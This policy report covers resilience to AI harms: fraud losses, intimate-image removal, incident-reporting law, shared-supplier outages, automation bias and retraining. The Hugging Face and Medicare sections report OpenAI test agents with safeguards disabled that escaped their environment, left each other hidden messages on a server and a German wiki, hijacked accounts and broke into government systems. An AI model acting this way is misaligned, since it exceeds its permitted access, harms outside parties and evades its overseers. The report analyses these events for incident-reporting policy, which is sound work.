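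Repaying victims helps them recover, but it does not by itself reduce fraud. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, recorded losses of £451 million in 2024 from transfers that people were tricked into making. Losses in the first half of 2025 were £257 million, 12% more than in the same period of 2024. These totals include fraud without AI, and nobody knows how much of the money was lost to fakes.

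### Removing intimate images

Bengio and colleagues point out that AI-generated pornography harms the person whose face it shows even when everyone knows the images are synthetic. A label therefore does little to help the victim, who needs the images taken down.

The American Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or AI-generated. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had 48 hours to remove an image after a valid request, and must make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The victim does not have to prove who made the image. But someone has to find it first, a foreign site may ignore the request, and a platform trying to meet the deadline may remove lawful images.

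People can use StopNCII, a free service run by a British charity, before an image spreads. Their device turns the image into a digital fingerprint, and participating platforms block uploads that match it. The victim must already have a copy, so the service cannot block a fake that nobody has seen yet.

Removal on request also works poorly when there are many images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok, the chatbot built into X, produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days around the start of 2026. X responded by restricting how Grok could edit pictures of real people. No company can impose such restrictions on an image generator that people run on their own computers, so victims of images made this way have to rely on removal and the courts.

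## Incident reporting and testing whether defences work

An organisation can fix a weakness only if somebody finds it and reports it. Incident reporting means documenting and sharing cases in which an AI system failed or was misused in a potentially harmful way. The report's table lists it under adaptation, because what one organisation learns from an incident can help protect others. Reports can arrive late. In June 2026 an AI agent from OpenAI broke into an Australian government website, and the agency that runs the site received its first notice 83 days later.

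### The example of aviation

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a hill, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood the approach instructions. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same hill. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

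The American aviation regulator, the FAA, then invited pilots to report near misses. Few did, because the FAA could also punish them, so in 1976 the space agency NASA took over collecting the reports. NASA has no power over pilots. Its analysts remove the names, look for patterns and alert whoever can remove the danger. The FAA does not use the reports as evidence, and it waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days and meets some other conditions. These protections do not cover crimes or accidents. NASA now receives about 100,000 reports a year.

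After an accident, the airline must instead notify the National Transportation Safety Board immediately. The board investigates, publishes its findings and recommends changes, but cannot fine anyone.

An incident report is useful only if someone notices the event, recognises that it should be reported, and tells the right people soon enough and in enough detail. Those people then have to change something. Aviation has advantages at almost every step. Crashes are obvious, pilots usually know when they have had a near miss, and many airlines fly the same types of aircraft, so one correction can protect them all. But an AI agent that breaks into a computer system may leave few traces that the victim would notice, and the developer's record of the break-in is one among billions.

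### Databases, private warnings and compulsory reports

Public databases collect AI incidents mainly from the news. The AI Incident Database numbers each case and lists the dates, the organisations involved and the news reports about it. Record 1228 concerns applicants to a housing programme in New South Wales whose personal data ended up in ChatGPT. The incident dates from 12 March 2025, but the state authority did not disclose it until 6 October. The record lists OpenAI as the alleged developer and deployer, but the mistake seems to have been the authority's, since it responded by restricting the use of unauthorised AI platforms. A ranking of companies by number of records would still count the incident against OpenAI.

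The OECD runs a monitor that automatically collects and classifies news reports. It separates incidents, in which an AI system led to harm, from hazards, in which it plausibly could have. The OECD's *Global Outage Disrupts OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex Services* (2026) explains that a worldwide failure of two widely used services was not in itself a harm under this framework. A researcher studying society's dependence on a few AI suppliers would therefore need more than a count of incidents.

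Both databases are useful for spotting types of harm that nobody expected. However, they can't include an event that only the developer knows about.

Companies also warn each other in private. American banks have done this since 1999 through a membership body called FS-ISAC, and leading AI developers share some warnings too. Private warnings can include details of an attack that would help criminals if published. But organisations outside the group don't receive them, and members may not report their own embarrassing failures.

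A legal duty to report can bring those failures to light, provided the law defines them clearly and the regulator has staff who can use the reports. Too broad a definition makes serious cases hard to find among trivial ones, while the regulator learns of a danger only after people are hurt if the definition is too narrow.

### What developers must report

Four sets of rules now cover developers of the most advanced models, or soon will.

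| Rules | Status in December 2026 | What developers must report | Recipient and deadline | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights; serious cybersecurity breaches | EU AI Office: 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for deaths, 15 for the rest | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
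| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Loss of control, or theft of or tampering with weights, that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Office of Emergency Services: 15 days. A suitable authority: 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California | Department of Financial Services: 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
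| Illinois, SB 315 | In force from January 2027, with annual independent audits from 2028 | Similar to California and New York | State authorities | |

The European duty comes from the AI Act, and the Code sets out one voluntary way to comply. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Code's deadlines run from the day the developer learns that its model was involved. The developer then sends further reports at least every four weeks, and a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident.

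California's threshold is much higher. The state defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A near miss counts only if a model used deception to get round its developer's controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count. In aviation, near misses are the main source of warnings.

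One event can fall under several definitions, so developers have to track them all. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* refers to investigations of "serious incidents" (the European term) or "critical safety incidents" (the Californian term). Neither the Code nor the Californian law requires a developer to warn the victim.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and software tools, announced an intrusion, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*. The attackers turned out to be AI agents that OpenAI was testing. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company had disabled certain safeguards to measure the models' full hacking ability. The agents got out of an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face to try to solve their test. An unreleased research model carried out most of these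 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved.

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI identified its own role. After an internal investigation, the company asked Hugging Face to revoke some of its login credentials, but Hugging Face had already revoked them because the attacker had used them. OpenAI's role was public by 22 July, six days after the first announcement.

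The earlier warnings took much longer to become public. Willison's timeline, drawn from a talk OpenAI gave in August, starts on 7 May. Within days, agents were leaving each other messages on an internal server that was not meant for messaging. On 26 May they gained indirect access to the internet. On 4 July their activity overloaded the server, and OpenAI deleted the messages, revoked the stolen credentials and repaired the flaw the agents had used. The main attack on Hugging Face came after these fixes. In September, Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) added that agents had hijacked accounts on the site and searched it for vulnerabilities as early as May.

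These were near misses, much like the United flight in 1974. If OpenAI had investigated them as near misses, or if Hugging Face had known about the probing, one of the two companies might have prevented the main attack.

The European Code fits the July attack best, since it names cyberattacks among the breaches that developers must report within five days. A first report would have told the public little, because such reports are confidential, and OpenAI's role soon came out anyway. The follow-up reports could have mattered more, since the Code asks developers to include the chain of events and the root cause. But the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. OpenAI could argue that an internal test of an unreleased model falls outside the Act, and a regulator could reply that the test stopped being internal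 when the agents reached another company's servers.

In California, whether OpenAI had to report the incident depends on the clause about deception. The agents bypassed OpenAI's controls, but that does not necessarily mean they deceived the company, and nobody was hurt. OpenAI could plausibly have concluded that it had nothing to report. New York's reporting duty was not yet in force, and its similar definition would raise the same doubt.

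OpenAI's agents had also used a German wiki as a message board, a case that fits the Code even less well. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that this was neither clearly a security breach nor a serious harm under the Code, and cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks without disclosing it. Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the American transparency laws passed so far "wouldn't actually cover these events".

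OpenAI responded with a voluntary scheme. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September, explains how the company will track, investigate and disclose cases of models behaving in unintended ways, and comes with six reports from the previous six months. It includes a new process for raising such problems inside the company (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases. The scheme is closer to aviation's approach than any of the laws are, because it includes behaviour that did no serious damage. But OpenAI writes the rules and can change them, and other developers have no obligation to follow.

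### The Medicare breach

Services Australia, a government agency, runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. On 19 June, Australian time, the agent failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then broke into the Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data.

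Nobody at Services Australia seems to have noticed the break-in. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after searching back through billions of agent runs. On 10 September the team emailed Services Australia's address for security tips from the public. Staff found the message almost 36 hours later in their daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator heard about it nine days after the email.

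| Delay | Length | What might have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record | Up to 54 days | Monitoring of agents while they run |
| From the record to the email | At least 29 days | A legal deadline |
| From the email to the Prime Minister's office | 9 days | A staffed contact point for urgent reports |

A reporting deadline would have shortened only the delay in the middle row. If OpenAI had told Services Australia within 72 hours of 12 August, the agency would have heard by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. A deadline that runs from the developer's discovery could not have shortened the first 54 days.

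The form of the notice probably added to the last delay. OpenAI's policy on flaws it finds in other organisations' software allows it to tell the owner privately and publish later. This suits a flaw that a researcher has found but not exploited. The email to Services Australia also described a "security vulnerability", although it said that the model had read parts of internal files and created a test file on the server. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information.

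The public learned of the breach on 24 September. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports the government's account of the files involved, and *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) adds that the agent may have compromised three other government systems.

None of the American laws would clearly have required a report, because the breach injured nobody and was far from catastrophic. The European Code might have, if the breach was serious enough and the research exemption did not apply, but that report would have gone to the AI Office in Brussels, not to the Australian victim. Existing cybersecurity laws usually require the victim to report, since the criminal is unlikely to. These laws work poorly when the victim hasn't noticed the breach and the only witness is a company overseas.

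### Punishment and candour

On 10 November the Australian government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident. One is that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", which would include misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the published review creates no duty and gives no start date. The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) reported the news as a decision to make reporting compulsory, which is stronger than what the review recommended.

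The Australian government has also announced firmer plans. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes a new regulator that could impose significant penalties on companies that do not "rapidly" report cybersecurity incidents. Legislation should follow in 2027. Including misaligned behaviour would make the Australian duty broader than California's and could let it cover cases like the German wiki.

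The review also suggests a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model. If this covered accidents that companies themselves report, their lawyers would have a strong reason to advise against looking too closely for accidents. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in its own logs and disclosed it, and several Australian experts then called for the company to be prosecuted. Aviation's rules suggest a compromise, in which a company that promptly reports an accidental breach gets some protection, while one that hides it gets none. The proposed offence could allow for this, because it applies only where a company fails to take reasonable steps. But AI developers are large companies and some of their accidents harm outsiders, so full immunity would be hard to defend.

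### "Uneven and largely untested"

Bengio and colleagues conclude in the 2026 edition that efforts to build resilience to AI are "uneven and largely untested". Some measures are much more mature than others, but even for the mature ones, most of the evidence that they work comes from threats that did not involve AI. The newest measures have not been systematically evaluated.

The verdict still holds at the end of 2026, although real events have tested a few measures. The Medicare case tested whether a government could receive and act on a warning from an AI developer, and the result was poor. In September 2026, OpenAI's route to Services Australia was a public inbox that staff checked once a day. Bengio and colleagues had written that legal and practical ways for developers, infrastructure operators and public authorities to share data with each other and across borders would help to build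 the evidence.

### Observe, orient, decide, act

To test measures more systematically, Bengio and colleagues suggest a cycle that John Boyd, a fighter pilot and strategist, devised to describe combat: observe, orient, decide and act. Each action changes the situation, so the cycle starts again. For resilience, observing includes forecasts, monitoring and incident reports, and orienting means interpreting them for a particular country or service. Officials then decide which measure to try, pilot it, and measure the outcome before and after wider use.

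The inbox at Services Australia is a good example. Suppose the government wants to know whether a contact point staffed around the clock would get warnings to the right people faster. The agencies and results below are invented.

- **Observe.** Officials send a realistic but harmless test warning to 40 agencies and record how long each takes to pass it to someone who can act. Only 12 manage it within four hours.
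- **Orient.** They look for the cause. In some agencies nobody reads the inbox at night. In others, staff read the message but treat it as a routine tip.
- **Decide.** They choose a staffed contact point with a short form that asks whether an intrusion has already happened. They also set a standard in advance: the pilot succeeds if at least 70% of agencies with the new system pass the test.
- **Act.** They randomly assign 20 agencies to the new system, leave the other 20 as they are, and send another test warning at an unannounced time. With the new system 17 agencies pass, compared with 6 without it.

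A gap of 85% to 30% is far larger than chance would be likely to produce with groups of this size, and random assignment makes it unlikely that the better-run agencies ended up in one group. The officials would also measure the cost of night shifts and count the false alarms. If the results were still good, they would extend the system to all 40 agencies and repeat the test a year later, because staff leave and attention fades.

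The pilot would test only one step in the process, and would not test whether an AI developer will send a warning. But it would cost little and take weeks, and its result would not go out of date when a new AI model appears. The results of a pilot of software that detects AI-generated video, by contrast, could be obsolete before anyone had analysed the data.

### Learning about rare disasters

The same approach does not work directly on catastrophes, because they are too rare. If disasters occur at a constant average rate of *r* a year, the probability of seeing none in *n* years is e^(−*rn*). This falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3, so *n* years without a disaster can rule out only rates above roughly 3/*n*. A government that has seen no disaster in the ten years since it adopted a defence could still face a rate as high as 0.3 a year, or about one every three years, so it has learned very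 little about the defence.

Trials have a similar problem. Suppose that 2% of hospitals suffer a crippling cyberattack each year and a new measure would halve that. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in one year, researchers would need about 2,300 hospitals with the measure and another 2,300 without it. They could use far fewer by measuring something they can observe at every hospital, such as how long it takes to restore a test system from backups. The trial would then rely on faster restoration also reducing harm in a real attack, which is plausible but needs separate evidence.

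Exercises can test how people and organisations work together under pressure, including in events that have never happened. From January to August 2019, the US health department ran Crimson Contagion, which simulated an influenza pandemic that began in China. The exercise found too little funding, shortages of protective equipment and confusion over who was in charge. The government had not fixed these problems when the coronavirus pandemic began a few months later, and all of them appeared again. Exercises are also limited because participants know that nobody will die and organisers can include only the failures they think of.

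A baseline records how well prepared an organisation was before a measure began, so that evaluators can tell whether anything has changed. Many baselines rely on self-reporting. In a 2024 survey of central government bodies reported by ANAO, Australia's national audit office, 82% said they had a plan for responding to cyber incidents, and 71% rated their backups at the second of three maturity levels. The auditors also examined Services Australia, which agreed to ten recommendations for managing incidents better. Organisations can easily report having a plan, so the 36 hours that OpenAI's email waited two years later are probably a better measure of readiness for this kind of warning.

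Some advisers would put less weight on estimating probabilities. The OECD's December 2026 article *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* presents a guide that recommends reducing vulnerabilities, limiting the spread of harm and keeping the ability to adapt, even where nobody can say how likely a disaster is. This is sensible for cheap measures with several uses, but to choose between expensive ones, governments still need at least a rough idea of which dangers are more likely and which measures work.

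### The missing reports

All of this evidence is weaker if most incidents go unreported. In 2022 the FBI secretly gained access to the computers of a ransomware gang called Hive, which let it compare the gang's list of victims with complaints to police. Only about 20% of the victims had reported the attack.

Under-reporting also makes trends hard to interpret. When a new reporting duty takes effect, the number of reports usually rises, even if the number of incidents does not. More thorough searching also raises the number of reports. OpenAI disclosed many cases in the autumn of 2026 partly because it had gone back through its logs, and a developer that never looked would appear safer. NASA similarly warns that its aviation reports show that a problem exists but not how often it occurs.

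Investigators can estimate the number of missing cases by comparing two lists. If a regulator has *a* incidents on its list, journalists have *b* on theirs, and *c* appear on both, the estimated total is

*a* × *b* / *c*

With 40 incidents on the regulator's list, 30 on the journalists' and 12 on both, the estimated total is 100. The two lists contain 58 different incidents, so 42 would be missing from both. The method assumes that being on one list does not make an incident more likely to be on the other. Dramatic incidents tend to appear on both, so the true total is probably higher.

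A regulator with access to a developer's logs could measure the gap more directly. Suppose auditors check a random 10,000 of a million agent runs and find four incidents that the developer had not reported. The best estimate is 400 unreported incidents across the million runs, although with only four cases the true number could be anywhere from about 110 to 1,000. OpenAI's billions of runs are too many for people to read, so the auditors would need an AI model to do most of the checking and would have to test how many incidents it misses.

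## Keeping institutions and essential services working

Essential services depend on one another, so a failure in one can stop another that has nothing wrong with it. A hospital whose backups pass every test can still turn patients away because its staff can't get to work. Bengio and colleagues give the example of Hurricane Sandy, which hit New York in October 2012. The airports resumed operations relatively quickly, but road and rail delays kept airline employees from reaching them, so flight delays continued that better flood defences at the airports would not have prevented.

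AI adds another way for failures to spread, because many organisations may rely on the same model.

### Sharing a supplier

Section 3.1 of the 2026 edition repeats the earlier editions' warning about single points of failure. Bengio and colleagues write there that even models from different companies may share weaknesses, because separately developed systems seem to process information in similar ways. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) states that the three largest suppliers reportedly hold over 60% of the market for access to models through programming interfaces. Dependence is also growing. According to the OECD, 20.2% of firms used AI in 2025, up from 8.7% in 2023.

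Sharing a supplier makes organisations more likely to fail at the same time, even though the average organisation is no less reliable. If 100 hospitals have appointment systems that each fail on 1% of days, an average of one system is down per day, whether the hospitals use the same AI model or 100 different ones. If the failures are independent, ten or more hospitals fail together on fewer than one day in ten million, so an affected hospital can nearly always send patients to a neighbour. If all 100 depend entirely on one model, they all fail together on three or four days a year, and none can take another's patients.

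The best-documented failure of this kind involved ordinary security software. On 19 July 2024 the American firm CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had already affected 8.5 million machines. These were less than 1% of all Windows computers, but they included some at airlines, banks, broadcasters, doctors' surgeries and emergency call centres. Tully and colleagues detected disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals for which they had data (*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, 2025).

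Recovery was slow because many crashed machines could not receive the correction over the internet. Technicians had to restart them by hand and delete a file. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, partly because the system that assigns crews to flights had fallen too far behind. Crews were in the wrong places even though the airports were open, as had happened after Sandy.

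CrowdStrike had sent the update to everyone at once, but it now releases such updates in stages. If it had started with 1% of the affected machines and stopped there, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. AI developers can release model updates in the same way, but worse answers are harder to notice than a crash. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, after a few days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's pre-release tests had not caught the problem.

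Three leading AI services, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, also had overlapping outages on 3 September 2026, which Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, calls unusual. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports a routing error at OpenAI, an infrastructure problem at Anthropic and an outage at a Memphis computing centre belonging to SpaceXAI, which develops Grok. Some Grok services were down for about three and a half hours, and SpaceXAI also apologised to its "compute partners" (Bell, 2026, *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'*). CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* says the failures could have been a coincidence or the result of an unseen shared dependency.

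*Global AI Blackout* (Tiwari, 2026) reports more than 35,000 complaints about ChatGPT in the United States. That figure is a count of frustrated users and provides little evidence about whether any hospital or bank had to stop work.

The cause of an outage matters to anyone who keeps a second model as a backup. If two services are each down 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year, and their outages are independent, both will be down at once for less than one hour a year. If a tenth of each service's downtime comes from a computing centre that both use, this overlap rises to over nine hours. Customers can't tell which figure is closer without knowing which suppliers each service depends on.

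Financial regulators in the EU have begun to collect this information. Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks to keep a register of their technology suppliers and to plan how they would leave the important ones. Regulators use the registers to find companies that many banks depend on, and then oversee those companies directly. Their first list, from November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic. A health ministry could keep a similar register for hospitals.

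### What the person in the loop must be able to do

Human-in-the-loop design keeps people involved in an automated process so that critical functions can continue when an AI system fails. It works only if those people can notice a failure, have the authority to respond and know how to do the work themselves.

If a council office used AI to assess claims for emergency housing, an outage would be obvious. But if the model started rejecting valid claims, staff would notice only if they could see the evidence behind each decision and regularly checked a sample. Someone on duty would need the authority to switch the model off without waiting for a director. The office would then need paper forms, a list of claimants stored outside the system, and enough trained staff to take over.

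Manual work is usually slower, so a queue builds up. If 1,000 claims arrive each day and the staff can process 300 by hand, a three-day outage leaves

(1,000 − 300) × 3 = 2,100

claims waiting. With the AI running again, the office can process 1,100 a day, only 100 more than arrive, so it needs another 21 days to catch up. It should therefore decide in advance which claims can't wait, such as those from families with nowhere to sleep that night.

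Staff must also be willing to overrule the model. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs and discount evidence against them. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested for this by having 27 radiologists classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. In the main set of 40 scans, 12 of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

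| Radiologists | Correct answers when the suggestion was right | Correct answers when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the best group was usually wrong when the suggestion was wrong. Some of the gap may reflect harder scans. But a real system that makes fewer mistakes could leave doctors less alert to the mistakes it does make.

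Software design also affects whether people correct AI mistakes. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions for labelling data. They were less likely to correct a mistake if this took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI. A system that accepts an approval with one click but requires a written reason for a rejection will probably get too many approvals.

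Adding a person to an AI system does not reliably improve decisions, even when everything is working. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. This is a reason to be careful about where people review an AI system's work, but someone still needs to be able to take over in an outage.

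That person's skills may have faded by then. The 2026 edition cites a study in which doctors' ability to find tumours without AI dropped by "6%" within months of its introduction. The study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025), covered four Polish centres. Doctors working without AI found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the centres adopted AI and 22.4% afterwards. The fall is six percentage points, or about a fifth of the original rate, so the report's "6%" understates it. The study was not randomised, and other changes, such as a heavier workload, may explain part of the decline.

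Some skills fade faster than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a simulator with less and less automation. The pilots could still control the aircraft fairly well by hand, but they had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. Hospital outage drills should therefore make staff choose treatments themselves, as well as fill in paper forms.

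AI tools can be designed to do less damage to skills. The United Nations panel describes a trial with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye. An ordinary chatbot improved results in mathematics practice by 48%, but the students who used it did worse in a later assessment. A version that gave hints and guided students step by step improved practice results by 127% and reduced the harm to later assessment results. The trial tested teenagers who were still learning, so it is only indirect evidence about experienced staff.

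Human review becomes harder as AI agents take more actions. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each decision can check 960 in an eight-hour day, so an agent that makes 10,000 decisions a day would need more than ten reviewers. The panel would focus human reviewers on uncertain cases, ethical judgements, decisions that depend heavily on context and work that software can't yet verify. It also warns that institutions built around human-in-the-loop software don't fit agents that can cause harm with no identifiable person in the loop. Governments have not yet set measurable requirements for oversight, with clear expectations about who intervenes and whether an action can be undone. One practical approach would be to let agents take reversible actions alone but require a person to approve irreversible ones.

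### Staff, powers, plans and practice

Institutional capacity is an organisation's ability to do its job, including in an emergency. For example, if a health regulator learns one night that a model used in many hospitals is recommending the wrong drug doses, it needs technical staff who can reproduce the fault and the legal authority to make the hospitals stop using the model or the supplier withdraw it. A response plan should set out who calls the hospitals and what they should use instead. Exercises can then test whether the plan works, including whether the right people can be reached.

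Governments have built parts of this.

| Part of capacity | Example | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | The UK AI Security Institute has its own researchers, who test leading models | It is not a regulator and cannot block a release |
| Authority | The European Commission can evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their sale | It has had these enforcement powers only since August 2026 |
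| Response plans | The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, published a playbook for AI security incidents in January 2025 | It is voluntary and mainly about sharing information |
| Exercises | CISA brought together more than 50 experts in June 2024 to rehearse a response to an AI security incident | The exercise lasted four hours |

Technical expertise, legal power and responsibility for essential services are split between different bodies. Britain's AI specialists have no power to stop a model's release. The European Commission does, but it must compete with AI companies to hire specialists. Both deal mainly with models and their developers. Health services and local authorities are responsible for keeping hospitals open during an outage, but they rarely employ anyone who could diagnose a faulty model.

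The panel reports that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, and calls the institutions for independent assessment "embryonic". It also says that most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to keep up with the technology, but its source is a 2024 article, so the claim may miss some recent hiring. The gap is wider in poorer countries. The panel cites UN trade and development figures showing that 118 countries, most of them in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance, and that fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy.

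The panel notes that the usual measures of capacity count inputs, such as investments, training programmes and institutions. It found more than 40 types of governance instrument in use, from laws to company codes, but little evidence of how well they work. It plans a separate brief on the subject.

Governments want help building capacity. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that they were the only group to rank capacity-building first in the consultations before the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, while most other groups put safety first. The two priorities are closely linked because a government without technical staff can't check whether a developer is following its safety rules.

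### Cushioning job losses

Essential services also depend on people having an income, and public budgets depend on the taxes they pay. The measures against job losses in §3.5 include skill monitoring, unemployment insurance and retraining.

AI's effect on jobs is difficult to monitor because the early evidence conflicts. The United Nations panel compares American data, in which employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by about 15% relative to others, with Danish data showing almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. The panel concludes that the same technology can have different results under different institutions. That may be true, but this comparison is poor evidence for it because the American figure covers only young workers in certain jobs. Bengio and colleagues cite another American study that, much like the Danish one, found no overall effect. An average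 for the whole workforce can hide losses among people starting their careers, so governments should track jobs by age and occupation.

Employers' explanations are also unreliable. The panel warns of "AI washing", in which companies exaggerate what their AI can do, and says this is a particular problem when companies blame layoffs on AI. It suggests that developers give national statisticians privacy-protected access to data on how people use their products.

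Unemployment insurance may miss the people who lose work first. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, the monthly earnings of writers on an online freelance platform were 5.2% lower four months after ChatGPT's release. Freelancers often have no unemployment insurance, and graduates who can't find a first job usually haven't worked long enough to claim it. To cushion these losses, governments would have to change who is eligible, and they could do so before they know how large the losses will be.

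Retraining can help, but slowly and unevenly. *What Works?* (Card, Kluve and Weber, 2018) reviewed more than 200 studies of employment programmes. The average effect on employment was close to zero in the first year and became more positive after two or three years, especially for programmes that built skills. Most American states pay unemployment benefit for no more than 26 weeks, so many people would run out of money before a long course helped them find work.

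*Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman, 2018) studied Americans who had lost their jobs to foreign competition. Those who got into a federal programme of retraining and income support earned about $50,000 more over ten years than similar workers who did not. Their advantage had disappeared by the end of the ten years, possibly because the new skills had also lost value. Skills may go out of date even faster if AI keeps improving.

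Retraining works best when courses are designed around jobs that local employers are trying to fill. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz et al., 2022) examined randomised trials of such courses for low-wage workers and found earnings gains of more than 10%, and in some cases about a third. These programmes screen applicants and provide a lot of personal support, so a government could not expect the same results from a cheap online course open to everyone. They also need employers with vacancies. If AI reduces hiring across many occupations at once, retraining will mostly change who gets the remaining jobs, and income support will matter more.

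### AI inside government

Bengio and colleagues also argue that AI could strengthen public administration. AI could take over some work when staff are overwhelmed, make it cheaper to check that companies follow the rules, verify people's identities and help officials hear from citizens more often. In the housing office, for example, it could sort a surge of claims after a storm so that staff see the most urgent ones first. The 2026 edition's evidence for these benefits comes mainly from forecasts.

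Early trials of AI assistants in government have had mixed results. In late 2024 the British government gave 20,000 civil servants an AI assistant, and they reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. A smaller evaluation at the Department for Business and Trade also found time savings on some tasks, but no evidence that they made the department more productive. Self-reported savings are a weak measure because people may forget the time they spend correcting the assistant's mistakes.

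Automation can also spread an official mistake quickly. From 2015 Australia's "Robodebt" scheme used annual tax records to look for people who had received too much welfare. It divided their annual income evenly across 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and was unemployed for the other six therefore appeared to earn A$1,000 every fortnight, including while they were properly claiming benefits. The government had removed most of the human checks. In 2020 it promised to refund 470,000 debts. The scheme used simple arithmetic. A more capable AI system might have spotted the error, but its decisions would also have been harder for claimants to check.

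A government that can see more of what happens in society can respond faster, but it can also watch people more closely. Bengio and colleagues warn that systems for analysing large streams of government data could enable surveillance and social control. The United Nations panel says AI has already expanded the capacity to monitor whole populations, and that people often can't challenge decisions because the systems behind them are too opaque.

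The Dutch system SyRI shows how one system can serve both purposes. It combined records on work, taxes, housing and benefits to identify people who might be committing fraud, and the authorities used it in poorer neighbourhoods. In February 2020, a court in The Hague struck down the law behind it for violating the right to private life. The judges accepted that the state could use new technology to fight fraud, but objected that the public could not check how SyRI chose its suspects.

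## Who pays for resilience

Many of the defences described so far cost one organisation money and mostly protect others. A hospital that reports an attack quickly spends staff time on a warning that helps every other hospital. Bengio and colleagues argue in §3.5 that each organisation tends to spend too little on resilience because the benefits are so widely spread. AI developers bear only part of the cost of the harm their products may cause, so they have limited reason to fund the shortfall.

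### A defence that nobody buys

Suppose that a regional service could warn hospitals about AI-assisted attacks. It would cost $10 million a year and prevent an average of $30 million of damage a year, divided like this:

| Who avoids the damage | Total saving a year | Saving for each |
|---|---|---|
| 50 hospitals | $12 million | $240,000 |
| 1 million households | $15 million | $15 |
| One AI developer, through fewer lawsuits | $3 million | $3 million |

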